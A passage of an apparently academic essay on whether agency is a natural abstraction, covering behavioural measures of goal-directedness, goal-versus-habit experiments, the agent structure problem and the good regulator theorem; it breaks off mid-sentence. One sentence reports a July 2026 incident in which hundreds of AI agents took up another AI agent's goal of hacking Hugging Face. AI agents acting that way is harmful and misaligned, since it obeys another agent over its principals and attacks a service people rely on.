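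The review also objects that information theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If each output of such a function comes from only one input, the entropy of the input given the output is zero, but nobody can in practice recover the input from the output alone. Similarly, a network's weights could determine its goal, but people who examined the weights might be unable to find it.

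### Who chooses the parts

*Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already shown that whether the parts contain redundant information can depend on this division. They imagine two particles on a line that are either both to the right of some point or both to the left of it. Each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions share that information. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundant information is gone.

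The same thing happens in the example with the tiles if we put all thousand layouts into one part and all thousand heuristics into the other. Two games with the same layout get the same press, whatever the goal is, so each part reveals which games have matching layouts. This pattern of matches is now the natural latent, and its 999 bits don't include the goal. The specialists and games are the same as before, so this change comes only from the grouping.

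Someone comparing specialists will naturally divide the data by game, and under that division the goal is the right answer. The choice of division is harder in Ruthenis's extension of the argument, which replaces the many games with one world described at many levels. Scientists aren't told where chemistry's rules stop and biology's start, and a different division might give a different summary.

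*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines a summary relative to its purpose. To test a summary, one imagines a system that fits it but is otherwise as random as possible, then asks the same question about that system and the real one. The difference in the answers measures how much the summary "leaks" for that question. In the tile example, "the goal is red" doesn't leak if the question is which tile the seventh specialist will reach. If the question is which button it will press, the summary leaves two equally likely answers and so leaks one bit, unless the layout is also given.

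Millidge still expects some summaries to be good for many different questions. His intuition, which is close to the idea behind Wentworth's telephone theorem, is that interacting random processes preserve only a few kinds of information, so people with quite different interests can use the same summary.

### Is agency a real category?

Ruthenis's title makes a broader claim than that one variable satisfies two conditions. If agency is a natural abstraction, many different observers should converge on it as a category. Philosophers have a related notion, the *natural kind*, a category that reflects real structure in the world and not just human convention. A natural abstraction may not be a natural kind. Chan, Lang and Jenner think that cars are probably a natural abstraction in the same way that trees are, but philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

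*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on prior choices by whoever is asking. An earlier philosophical account holds that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that each of these four conditions depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

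For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For a program that chooses actions with a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change quantities such as the best available policy. Whether something is the source of its own actions similarly depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. A bird flapping its wings seems to qualify, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not.

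Goals are the most important case for Ruthenis. Abel and colleagues point out that we could credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour have long known a mathematical version of this problem, which is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out silly answers, they have to add some principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

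Adaptation also depends on what the observer counts as a change in behaviour. The network with the table looks adaptive because it presses different buttons in different games, but it could also be described as completely fixed because it always presses the same button in the same game. Abel and colleagues offer all this as a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

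In the tile example, an observer can check what each button does before a specialist presses one, so its behaviour can show that she is wrong about whether it is pursuing a colour. A machine that pressed buttons at random would reach the same colour in all ten games only about once in 512 attempts. If she could instead decide what each button does after seeing which one was pressed, any sequence of presses would count as the pursuit of red.

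She still has to decide in advance which goals to consider. If she allows goals such as "red in the first game, blue in the next two, then red again", every sequence of presses fits some goal. Abel and colleagues are right that her conclusion depends on this decision. Their claim that such choices are arbitrary is harder to accept, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and two physicists in different frames can still agree about all the facts.

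A separate doubt about agency draws on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that questions about whether someone is the same person over time are questions about other facts. "The same person" is, on his view, a useful description of those facts that can fail in unusual cases. Agency may likewise be shorthand for several separate abilities, such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and processing information. The shorthand works well among humans but could mislead us about AI systems. Someone who treats agency as a single thing with a perfect form may expect every partial example to develop towards that form. Ruthenis's story of a planner that gradually takes over from its heuristics may make this mistake.

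A defender of agency as a category can answer that most useful concepts in biology are shorthand too. On Quine's view, a kind is legitimate if it is useful in science, which would make agency as legitimate as many others. The defender can also give up the ideal of agency, usually an agent that maximises one consistent measure of value, and keep the more modest idea of a system that steers towards outcomes.

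Wentworth defends the category of agents while accepting that it depends on the observer. In *Yes, It’s Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, he compares it to the crab shape, which evolved several times in unrelated lineages. Because the lineages are separate, biologists expect the crabs to differ and need to explain why they are similar. Wentworth accepts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which treating something as an agent means predicting it by working out what it ought to believe and want. Two people may therefore treat different things as agents. But people largely agree that humans are agents and rocks are not, and Wentworth wants to know why.

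He expects the answer to be some structure in the world that is useful to recognise for many purposes, though he leaves describing it for later. One reader contrasted "hot", which depends on how a particular body's nerves are tuned, with an orange, which contains molecules the body can use for energy regardless of what anyone thinks. The reader thought agents were like oranges in this respect, but suspected that "agency" would turn out to be several concepts. Wentworth called it a great comment.

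Another reader, commenting under *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, suggests that the agreement might come from a pressure to compress, which every kind of mind faces because storing information takes resources. Describing a system as a goal and something that carries it out takes little information. When a cat chases one mouse and then another, an observer has to update only the goal. The tile example has the same form, with one procedure that stays fixed and one bit that can change. The commenter concedes that this doesn't explain why the world contains systems that can be described so briefly.

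The agreement that impresses Wentworth is also agreement among humans, who have similar brains and learn from one another. As Chan, Lang and Jenner note, similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. Agreement about easy cases, such as humans and rocks, also doesn't settle difficult ones, such as bacteria, thermostats and trained networks. Wentworth grants that people can agree less than they seem to, and gives "consciousness" as a likely example. To measure agreement, he recommends asking people for examples instead of definitions, because people are bad at defining their own concepts.

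In the gas example, the usefulness of a summary can depend on how the gas behaves and what instruments the observer has, as well as on her interests. Suppose she cares only about the position of a single molecule. Chaotic motion soon makes her ordinary measurements of the molecule worthless, and after that pressure, volume and temperature are her best guide to where it might be. Much more precise instruments would let her do better for a while.

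Something similar is true of goals in the tile example. An observer who has examined a few specialists needs to know G to predict which tile the next one will reach, whatever her reason for asking. An engineer predicting which button will wear out first doesn't need to know G, because the specialists press left about half the time under either goal.

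## Telling goal pursuit from habit by behaviour

An observer who knows that the tile specialists pursue red can predict where the next one will end up without examining it. Dennett thought that having a goal amounts to little more than being predictable in this way. If we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has certain beliefs and desires, he counted it as really having them. He called this method the intentional stance. The alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the system's make-up and the laws of physics.

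Some systems suit one stance much better than the other. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the curve it follows, which Newton's laws give directly. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses a network from AlphaGo that plays Go well even without the program's search. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. So a goal can be the best description of a system even if the system never looks ahead.

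Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a pattern in data is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than listing them in full. The description can be imperfect, as long as it is still shorter when a list of the exceptions is included. He illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Some groups of cells keep their shape as they move across the grid, and a person who tracks these shapes can predict a great deal without following every cell. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind.

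The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues for a stricter rule in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. He says talk of goals is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat's episodes are already alike, since it closes the same switch whenever the room is cold. The thousand tile specialists would pass Bennett's test more easily, since their presses seem unrelated without reference to the red tile.

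### Every behaviour maximises something

Without such a rule, anything can count as having a goal. We can take the complete record of what a system did and define a utility function that gives one point for doing exactly that and zero for anything else. The system then maximises this function. Abel and colleagues note that, by this standard, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has a goal.

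This is the *triviality problem*. The made-up utility function is as long as the record it came from and does not predict behaviour in any situation outside that record. A goal is informative only if its description is short and predicts behaviour that was not used to construct it.

An illustration with made-up numbers shows when a goal gives the more compact description. Suppose that every ruleset contains 200 situations and that a player has four possible actions in each. Listing one action takes 2 bits, so listing the player's responses takes 400 bits per ruleset. The alternative is to describe a planner once, in 50,000 bits, and then give it the rules of each game in 100 bits. For *N* rulesets, the two descriptions cost:

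heuristics: 400 × *N* bits

planner: 50,000 + 100 × *N* bits

Each additional ruleset adds 300 fewer bits to the planner description than to the heuristics description, so the planner description is shorter once there are more than about 167 rulesets. With a thousand rulesets, the planner description takes 150,000 bits and the heuristics description takes 400,000.

The comparison changes if the rulesets share heuristics. If half of the responses are the same in every game, an observer can list those 100 responses once, in 200 bits, and then needs only 200 more bits for each game.

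| Rulesets | Separate heuristics (bits) | Half the responses shared (bits) | Planner and rules (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 2,200 | 51,000 |
| 167 | 66,800 | 33,600 | 66,700 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 200,200 | 150,000 |

The planner description now becomes the shorter one at 499 rulesets. If the games share three-quarters of the responses, each new game adds 100 bits to either description, so the planner's 50,000 bits always keep its description longer. But games that share so many responses probably share some rules too, which would also shorten the planner description. If half of the rules were common to all the games, for example, the planner description would be the shorter one from 996 rulesets onwards.

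A real player also makes moves that the planner would not. Correcting each one takes about nine bits, roughly eight to identify the situation among the 200 and between one and two to identify which of the other three actions the player took. About 32 corrections per game use up the 300-bit saving. So in the version without shared responses, a goal can still be the shorter description of a player who departs from the planner's moves in up to 16% of situations.

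The number of bits the planner adds to the description also depends on the observer. A person who predicts other people can use her own ability to plan, so she may need only the 100 bits of rules, and the goal description is then shorter from the first game. Orseau and colleagues face a related difficulty. If the physical descriptions may include any computer program, one of those programs is an interpreter that runs planners. The description of an agent as a mechanism is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that interpreter. They suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they need, which weakens this result.

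### Scoring behaviour

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for AI agents. It cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave it to them. The paper calls for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure whether a system has them. Two groups had already proposed measures that rely only on behaviour.

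Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent. They start with a set of possible agents, each with its own goal, and a set of possible *devices*, which map inputs directly to outputs. They then work out how probable the observed actions would be under each set, averaging over its members. If *M*ₐ is this probability for the agents and *M*ᵈ the probability for the devices, and the two were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

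P(agent | actions) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*ᵈ)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in the cell directly ahead.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were nearly 300 million to 1 that it was a device. It also counted as a device when it followed the walls, though an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid them. A trip to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, was still strong evidence of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

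In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. Treating the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal explained this path worse than treating it as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed their agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation fitted the same movements much better than the device explanation.

The formula gave random movement for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, although neither set described it well. It divides all the probability between agents and devices, so it has to treat something that is neither as one or the other. The result also depends on the devices' limited input, because a device that could react to its exact position on the grid could follow any shortest route by rote.

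MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. An observer proposes a utility function, predicts behaviour from it, and checks how much better those predictions are than random guessing. To avoid assuming that every agent is perfectly competent, MacDermott and colleagues use a whole range of predictions. For a single decision, these have the form:

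π_β(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β stands for competence. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes certain. Among all the policies that do equally well by the utility function, this one is the most random, so it adds no assumptions about behaviour beyond how well the system does. The score uses whichever β predicts best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions)]

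For a task with many decisions, one adds up the terms for all of them. In the paper's main example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is therefore 80%, with an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin toss would give −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always walks away also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. The researchers note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

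If nobody knows the utility function, one can search a class of functions for the one with the highest score. This brings back the triviality problem, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score under some utility function over actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring a system on the results of its actions, such as the squares it reaches. For the same reason, they think we would learn little from scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

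This choice greatly changes the total for the thousand tile specialists. If utility depends on reaching red, each press adds 0.69, for a total of about 693. If it depends on pressing the left button, the total is close to zero, since about half of the presses are on the right.

The experiments used a grid of four rows and ten columns with a cliff along its top edge. The player starts at one end of the cliff and has to reach the other, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When the researchers made the player choose more of its moves at random, the scores fell almost to zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score for the intended reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8. The larger goal makes the task easier, so more policies do well at it and success is weaker evidence of a goal.

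Searching for a utility function instead kept the score between 32 and 35, even with the larger goals. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the search found a function that rewarded only those. An observer who saw only the behaviour would therefore think the player had a narrower goal than the one it was given. For the smallest goal, the search scored 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the intended reward, because the method can miss the best function and gives only a lower bound.

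MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about goals that serve other goals. Suppose a traveller's choices affect whether she gets to Oxford only by affecting whether she gets to the airport. Her score for the airport is then at least as high as her score for Oxford. The researchers find this useful because they can look for signs of a distant goal in the early steps towards it. But this also means a high score for the airport doesn't show that she wanted to go there for its own sake.

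In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise this measure and others using a series of odd cases. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then reaches the black hole as reliably as any other behaviour. The formula seems to handle this case correctly if every choice leads to the same utility, because every mouse then scores zero, which means that its behaviour is no evidence of a goal.

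Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. These goals predict the same behaviour until someone sets up a situation where they differ, and goals can always be distinguished more finely. They also point out that the method treats the mouse as the only agent in the maze. If a second mouse is watching, the first may walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and working out what each expects of the other soon requires too much computation. They conclude that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment that also uses only outward behaviour, accepts that many agent descriptions can generally fit the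 same system.

More recent work tries to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. For example, if random play earns 2 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 10, and the model earns 6, its score is 0.5. The score depends on a correct estimate of the model's abilities, and a score above 1 would show that the estimate was too low.

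*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why the correction matters. A language model had to find its way to a goal square on grids of different sizes. The share of its moves that were optimal fell steadily as its distance from the goal increased, up to about 20 steps. Larger grids and more obstacles also made it less accurate. The model may simply find longer routes harder to work out, so the decline with distance need not mean that its goal weakens.

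### Taking away the reward

None of these scores can distinguish a planner from a set of habits that produces the same actions, which matters for Ruthenis's argument. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score can change when conditions change, and suggest that a system's true goals may be the ones that still predict its behaviour after somebody intervenes. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a related point in notes headed *Dennett's "The intentional stance"*. He wanted to be able to say that nothing he might tell a person would convince her that 2 + 2 = 5, which is a claim about how she would respond in many situations that haven't happened.

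Animal psychologists have long used an intervention of this kind. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson introduced a test, *outcome devaluation*, that separates the two. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train the rat, then make the food less attractive away from the lever, by letting the rat eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it sick after eating. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers food.

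Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because a rat that received the now disgusting pellets could learn from experience to stop pressing, even if it pressed from habit. If the rat immediately presses less without receiving any pellets, it knew what the lever produced and used the food's new value to decide. Some experiments use two levers that deliver different foods and devalue only one food. This distinguishes the effect of devaluation from general sluggishness, which would reduce pressing on both levers.

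After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that complex tasks tend to keep behaviour goal-directed, while damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, makes behaviour more habitual.

This is the reverse of the order in Ruthenis's story, where habits come first and a planner gradually takes over. The rat results are compatible with his story, because the rats could already plan before the experiment began and the lever worked the same way throughout. His argument also expects stored responses to be good enough when the rules don't change. But the rats show that a system able to plan can still come to do a task by habit.

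The same test could work on a trained network if researchers stopped its training and then changed what an outcome was worth. But they would have to know which outcome the network valued. Suppose the game-playing program from the first section ranks outcomes by the number in the corner of the screen. Researchers who announced that winning no longer counted might see no change in its behaviour and wrongly conclude that it ran on habit, when it was planning for the number.

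Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people. de Wit and colleagues ran five experiments between 2011 and 2016, and longer training did not make people less flexible in any of them. In one, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. They had either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. On average, the students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74% and to the other's by 2%, and the amount of practice made no significant difference.

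The second experiment replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and gave some people 96 practice trials per signal over two days. These people were no less flexible than those who had only four. In the third, participants earned coins by pressing keys until a "stock market crash" made some of the coins worthless. The last two experiments tried and failed to replicate the only earlier study in which long training had produced habits in people.

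These failures don't show that people lack habits. The statistical evidence against an effect was weak in the shock experiment, and a few days of key-pressing is little compared with years of locking the same front door. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* later reported that longer training on a phone game did make players less sensitive to a loss of value. More engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that brings out inflexible responses within about an hour, though its first version excluded about half of the participants from the analysis.

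In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed an influential explanation of how a brain might choose between planning and habit. Their *model-based* controller uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to, and evaluates the result. Their *model-free* controller stores one number for each action, an estimate of how much reward it brings, and adjusts that number after each reward. If the stored value is 0.4, the reward is 1, and the controller moves the value a tenth of the way towards the reward, the new value is 0.46. The number contains no information about what the reward was, so if the reward was food, being full doesn't change the number.

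The model-free controller needs a lot of experience before its estimates become reliable. The model-based one learns more from each experience, but small errors build up when it calculates many steps ahead. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the brain tracks how uncertain each controller's estimate is and acts on the more certain one. If so, planning should control behaviour early in training, and habit should take over in a simple task that stays the same for a long time.

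### Planning in two steps

Devaluation gives researchers only one brief test per outcome, because the animal soon learns that the lever has stopped working. Daw and others later devised the *two-step task*, in which every trial is a small test of planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the original version. A player first chooses between actions A and B. A leads to place *a* on 70% of trials and to place *b* on the other 30%, and B does the reverse. In either place, the player makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

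Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly in *b* and receives a reward. A model-free player raises its value for A and tends to choose A again. A model-based player learns that *b* is good, and since B usually leads there, it tends to switch to B. If A leads to *a* as usual and the player is rewarded, both types repeat A. So researchers can look for planning by checking whether a reward after a rare transition makes a player more likely to switch. People who know how the task works tend to show this pattern, often mixed with the model-free one.

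Planning brings a player almost no extra reward in the original task. When Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of player with their best settings, the model-based one received rewards on 55.7% of trials and the model-free one on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no advantage for planning in its simulations. Training that rewarded only success on this task would therefore be unlikely to favour a planner. Akam and colleagues also designed a simpler version with more predictable transitions and a larger difference between good and bad places. In that version, the model-based player received rewards on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%.

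The simpler version also made the model-free player look like a planner, even though that player ignores the transitions. When a player strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the right one. Right actions produce more rewards after common transitions and more failures after rare ones, so these two kinds of trial include many on which the player was going to repeat its choice anyway, as a planner would. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the false sign of planning disappeared when the analysis also accounted for whether each choice was right.

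This correction doesn't work on better habits. Akam and colleagues built a player with four fixed responses, each triggered by what happened at the end of the last trial:

- reward in *a*: choose A
- reward in *b*: choose B
- no reward in *a*: choose B
- no reward in *b*: choose A

If this player chooses A, lands in *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward, it switches to B as a planner would, but it never predicts where either action leads. Researchers can still tell it from a planner by looking at earlier trials, because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's also depends on the ones before.

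A more sophisticated player keeps a running estimate of which place is currently the good one and has a fixed response to each possibility. Its estimate depends on many past trials, so it passes that check too. It earned about as much as the model-based player (the difference was not significant). Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models of both to their choices and comparing the fits.

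In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a neural network by a model-free method and found that it showed the model-based pattern on a two-step task (*Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*). The network was recurrent, meaning its internal activity carried information from one trial to the next. After training, the researchers kept its connections fixed, so it adapted to the changing rewards through this activity alone. The result fits Ruthenis's expectation that a simple training process can produce a system that adapts in a more sophisticated way than the process itself. But the choice pattern alone doesn't show that the network planned, because a network that tracked the good place and responded to it from habit would produce a very similar pattern.

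One remedy is to change the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version in which A and B occasionally swap the places they usually lead to. After a swap, a player that responds to a reward in *a* by choosing A will usually end up in *b*. A planner that has noticed the swap chooses B.

This is a good test for a player that learned its habits before the first swap. It is weaker for a network that has trained through thousands of swaps, because the network could learn to track which place is good and which action leads there. It could then choose correctly using the same XOR rule that gave the right button in the tile example. A network that stored this rule would handle every swap correctly without ever comparing A with B. Researchers could detect this only by using a task with too many changing facts for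 any such formula, or by looking inside the network.

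## What success across environments proves about internal structure

Ruthenis expects a program that wins under each of a thousand rulesets to contain machinery for pursuing goals. The habit-driven players of the two-step task are a reason to doubt this, but that task has only a few changing facts to track. With enough environments, perhaps only a system that really plans could succeed in all of them, and it might be possible to prove this.

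Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that the architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. This is close to an optimiser as defined here. He admitted that the question was vague and mostly doubted that any definitions would make the answer both "yes" and useful. Researchers now call this question the *agent structure problem*. The page *Agent-Structure Problem* on the forum LessWrong says that the structure usually involves some search procedure.

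### The giant lookup table

The standard counterexample is a table that lists every possible history of observations, with an action next to each. With four possible observations at each step, the table needs about a million rows for the tenth step and about a trillion for the twentieth. But if a planner filled in the actions, the table behaves exactly as the planner would have, without predicting anything.

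Garrabrant didn't accept the table as a direct counterexample, because something has to produce it and perhaps only an agent-like process could. A program that prints every possible table doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody then has to find the right one. He therefore expanded the claim so that the agent-like architecture may be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever drew our attention to it. A reader asked about the *Sphex* wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. Garrabrant wanted his definition broad enough to count evolution as the agent-like process behind the wasp.

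This longer version doesn't help Ruthenis much. Every trained network has a training process in its history, and if evolution counts as agent-like, gradient descent probably does too. A network made entirely of habits would then satisfy the claim, but Ruthenis needs the machinery to be inside the network.

### A programme for a theorem

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) asks whether systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contain a world model and a search process. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair et al., 2024) sets out what a theorem on this question would need.

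Altair and colleagues start with a class of environments and a class of policies, and imagine running every policy in every environment for some length of time. They score each policy on its overall performance and keep only those above a threshold. Lookup tables can still pass, since any policy that does well has a table version that does equally well. So they also limit a policy's description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. A table is roughly the longest way to describe a given behaviour, so a tight enough limit excludes it and keeps shorter programs that do the same thing. If the limit is too tight, it excludes the agents as well.

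They then want to measure how much agent structure the remaining policies have. They provisionally divide this structure into a world model, a planning module and a representation of values, much as Garrabrant did. A lookup table might score zero. They hope that the remaining policies approach full agent structure as the running time grows, the required performance approaches the ideal and the length limit tightens. If so, someone who knew a network's size, running time and performance could calculate its minimum amount of agent structure.

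The environments have to differ in ways that can make simple rules fail. Altair and colleagues give the example of mazes without loops, where a policy succeeds if it ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" solves every such maze because none has loops, so adding a million more would not eliminate the rule. Adding mazes with loops could, since a wall-follower may circle forever without reaching an end in the interior. A deadline could too, because the rule explores many dead ends.

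None of this is a theorem, and Altair and colleagues say it isn't even a conjecture yet, because they have not defined most of the objects in it. There may be a family of policies that perform perfectly without any agent structure. The researchers would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

Readers of Wentworth's post had already suggested candidates. Alex Flint pointed out that a pathogen can make a large population cough, and that a computer with a stored exploit can take over many others on a timer. Another reader answered that neither does so robustly, since immune systems adapt and engineers patch software. Ruthenis proposed adding robustness to the claim, and gave the example of a thermostat that could keep a room warm even while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

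Flint also disputes the idea that a good agent must have separate parts. His alternative starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples several possible world models. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly for each, giving better models more weight. Flint argues that this eventually reaches the same plan as an agent that models the world first and then plans. A search of the computer's memory, however, would never find the system's overall model of the world.

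This is a good objection to looking for a world-model module and a planning module, but a weaker one to Ruthenis, because Flint's system still improves its plan by predicting results and would probably count as an optimiser. The system also needs more computation in general. Flint thought it would be very interesting if someone could show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

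### How many tests rule out a table

One part of the programme is easy to make precise. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a short post written during a fellowship with Altair, calculates the smallest table that could pass a given set of tests. The table has to represent every tested input and output, even if it uses the most efficient code for them. If it has *M* entries in total, and the *i*-th distinct string appears *n*ᵢ times among them, the table needs at least this many bits:

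sum over distinct strings of *n*ᵢ × log₂(*M* / *n*ᵢ)

In a compressed lookup table, common strings get short codes and rare ones get long codes. If all *M* entries are different, the table takes *M* × log₂ *M* bits. One of the post's examples is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. Suppose a box contains a 10,000-bit program that answers correctly on 502 inputs, chosen so that all 1,004 inputs and outputs are different. A table of those entries would need about 10,011 bits, so the program can't be a lookup table. A program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs it is tested on.

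The game-playing program from earlier has only five buttons, so its outputs often repeat. Suppose it makes the right choice on a billion different screens and uses each button equally often. By the same formula, a table of those choices would need about 34 billion bits. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each has only 1.6 billion bits, so it must do something other than look up whole screens.

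But that something could be a set of heuristics. The rule "If a saw is one step away, jump" covers millions of screens in a few bits. The post describes a similar hybrid, which first reduces its input to a remainder and then looks up the answer in a small table. The post classifies this as partly computing the function, because the first step captures something true about the function. To rule out tables anywhere in the program, one would have to rely on the number of distinct outputs, which would be almost useless for a game with five buttons.

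The post calls the result a "very weak" selection theorem. Applying the theorem requires knowing the program's length, and it doesn't identify which function the program computes, since another function might agree on every tested input. One commenter objected that nearly all real programs mix calculation and lookup, so the important question is which algorithm a program uses. This seems right for Ruthenis's argument, where the alternative to a planner is a large collection of general tricks rather than a lookup table with one row for each screen.

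### The good regulator

The much older *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is often cited as proof that capable systems must contain models. It claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) describes the original theorem's setup as having three variables: the system, the regulator and an output. The regulator observes the system and acts, and the two together determine the output. Regulation is good if the output has low entropy, meaning that it varies little. For example, suppose the weather can be cold, mild or warm, and a heater can run on high, medium or low. If each kind of weather has a setting that produces the same room temperature, the best simple regulator assigns that setting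 to that weather, and the theorem's "model" is just this assignment.

The three settings are stored responses, so a small bundle of heuristics qualifies as a model under the theorem. Even a constant response can qualify. If the room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect, leaving the heater on low regulates the temperature perfectly, though this response represents nothing about the weather. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) says that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a mathematics paper. Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) notes that people dispute whether the paper shows what it claims.

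Wentworth gives a modified version in which an information bottleneck forces an optimal and minimal regulator to build a model internally. He compares this to an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that a bottleneck can force a system to use a mesa-optimiser. Harwood's generalisation covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats both the world and the regulator as computer programs that exchange data.

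Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model in them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having a model. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that can accompany it while regulation is succeeding. The observer treats that list as the regulator's "belief" in that state. On this interpretation, a thermostat whose switch is closed believes that the room is cold.

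Interpreting a regulator as having a model of its environment proves little about its mechanism. Virgo and colleagues write that an observer can attribute to the regulator a model that matches the true environment, but doesn't have to, and that a simpler model may make more sense.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state exactly and receives a goal as input. Its policy gives one definite action for each combination of history and goal.

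A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the sequence. Goals can also offer a choice. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or alert an engineer. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, but for every goal up to depth *n* it must satisfy

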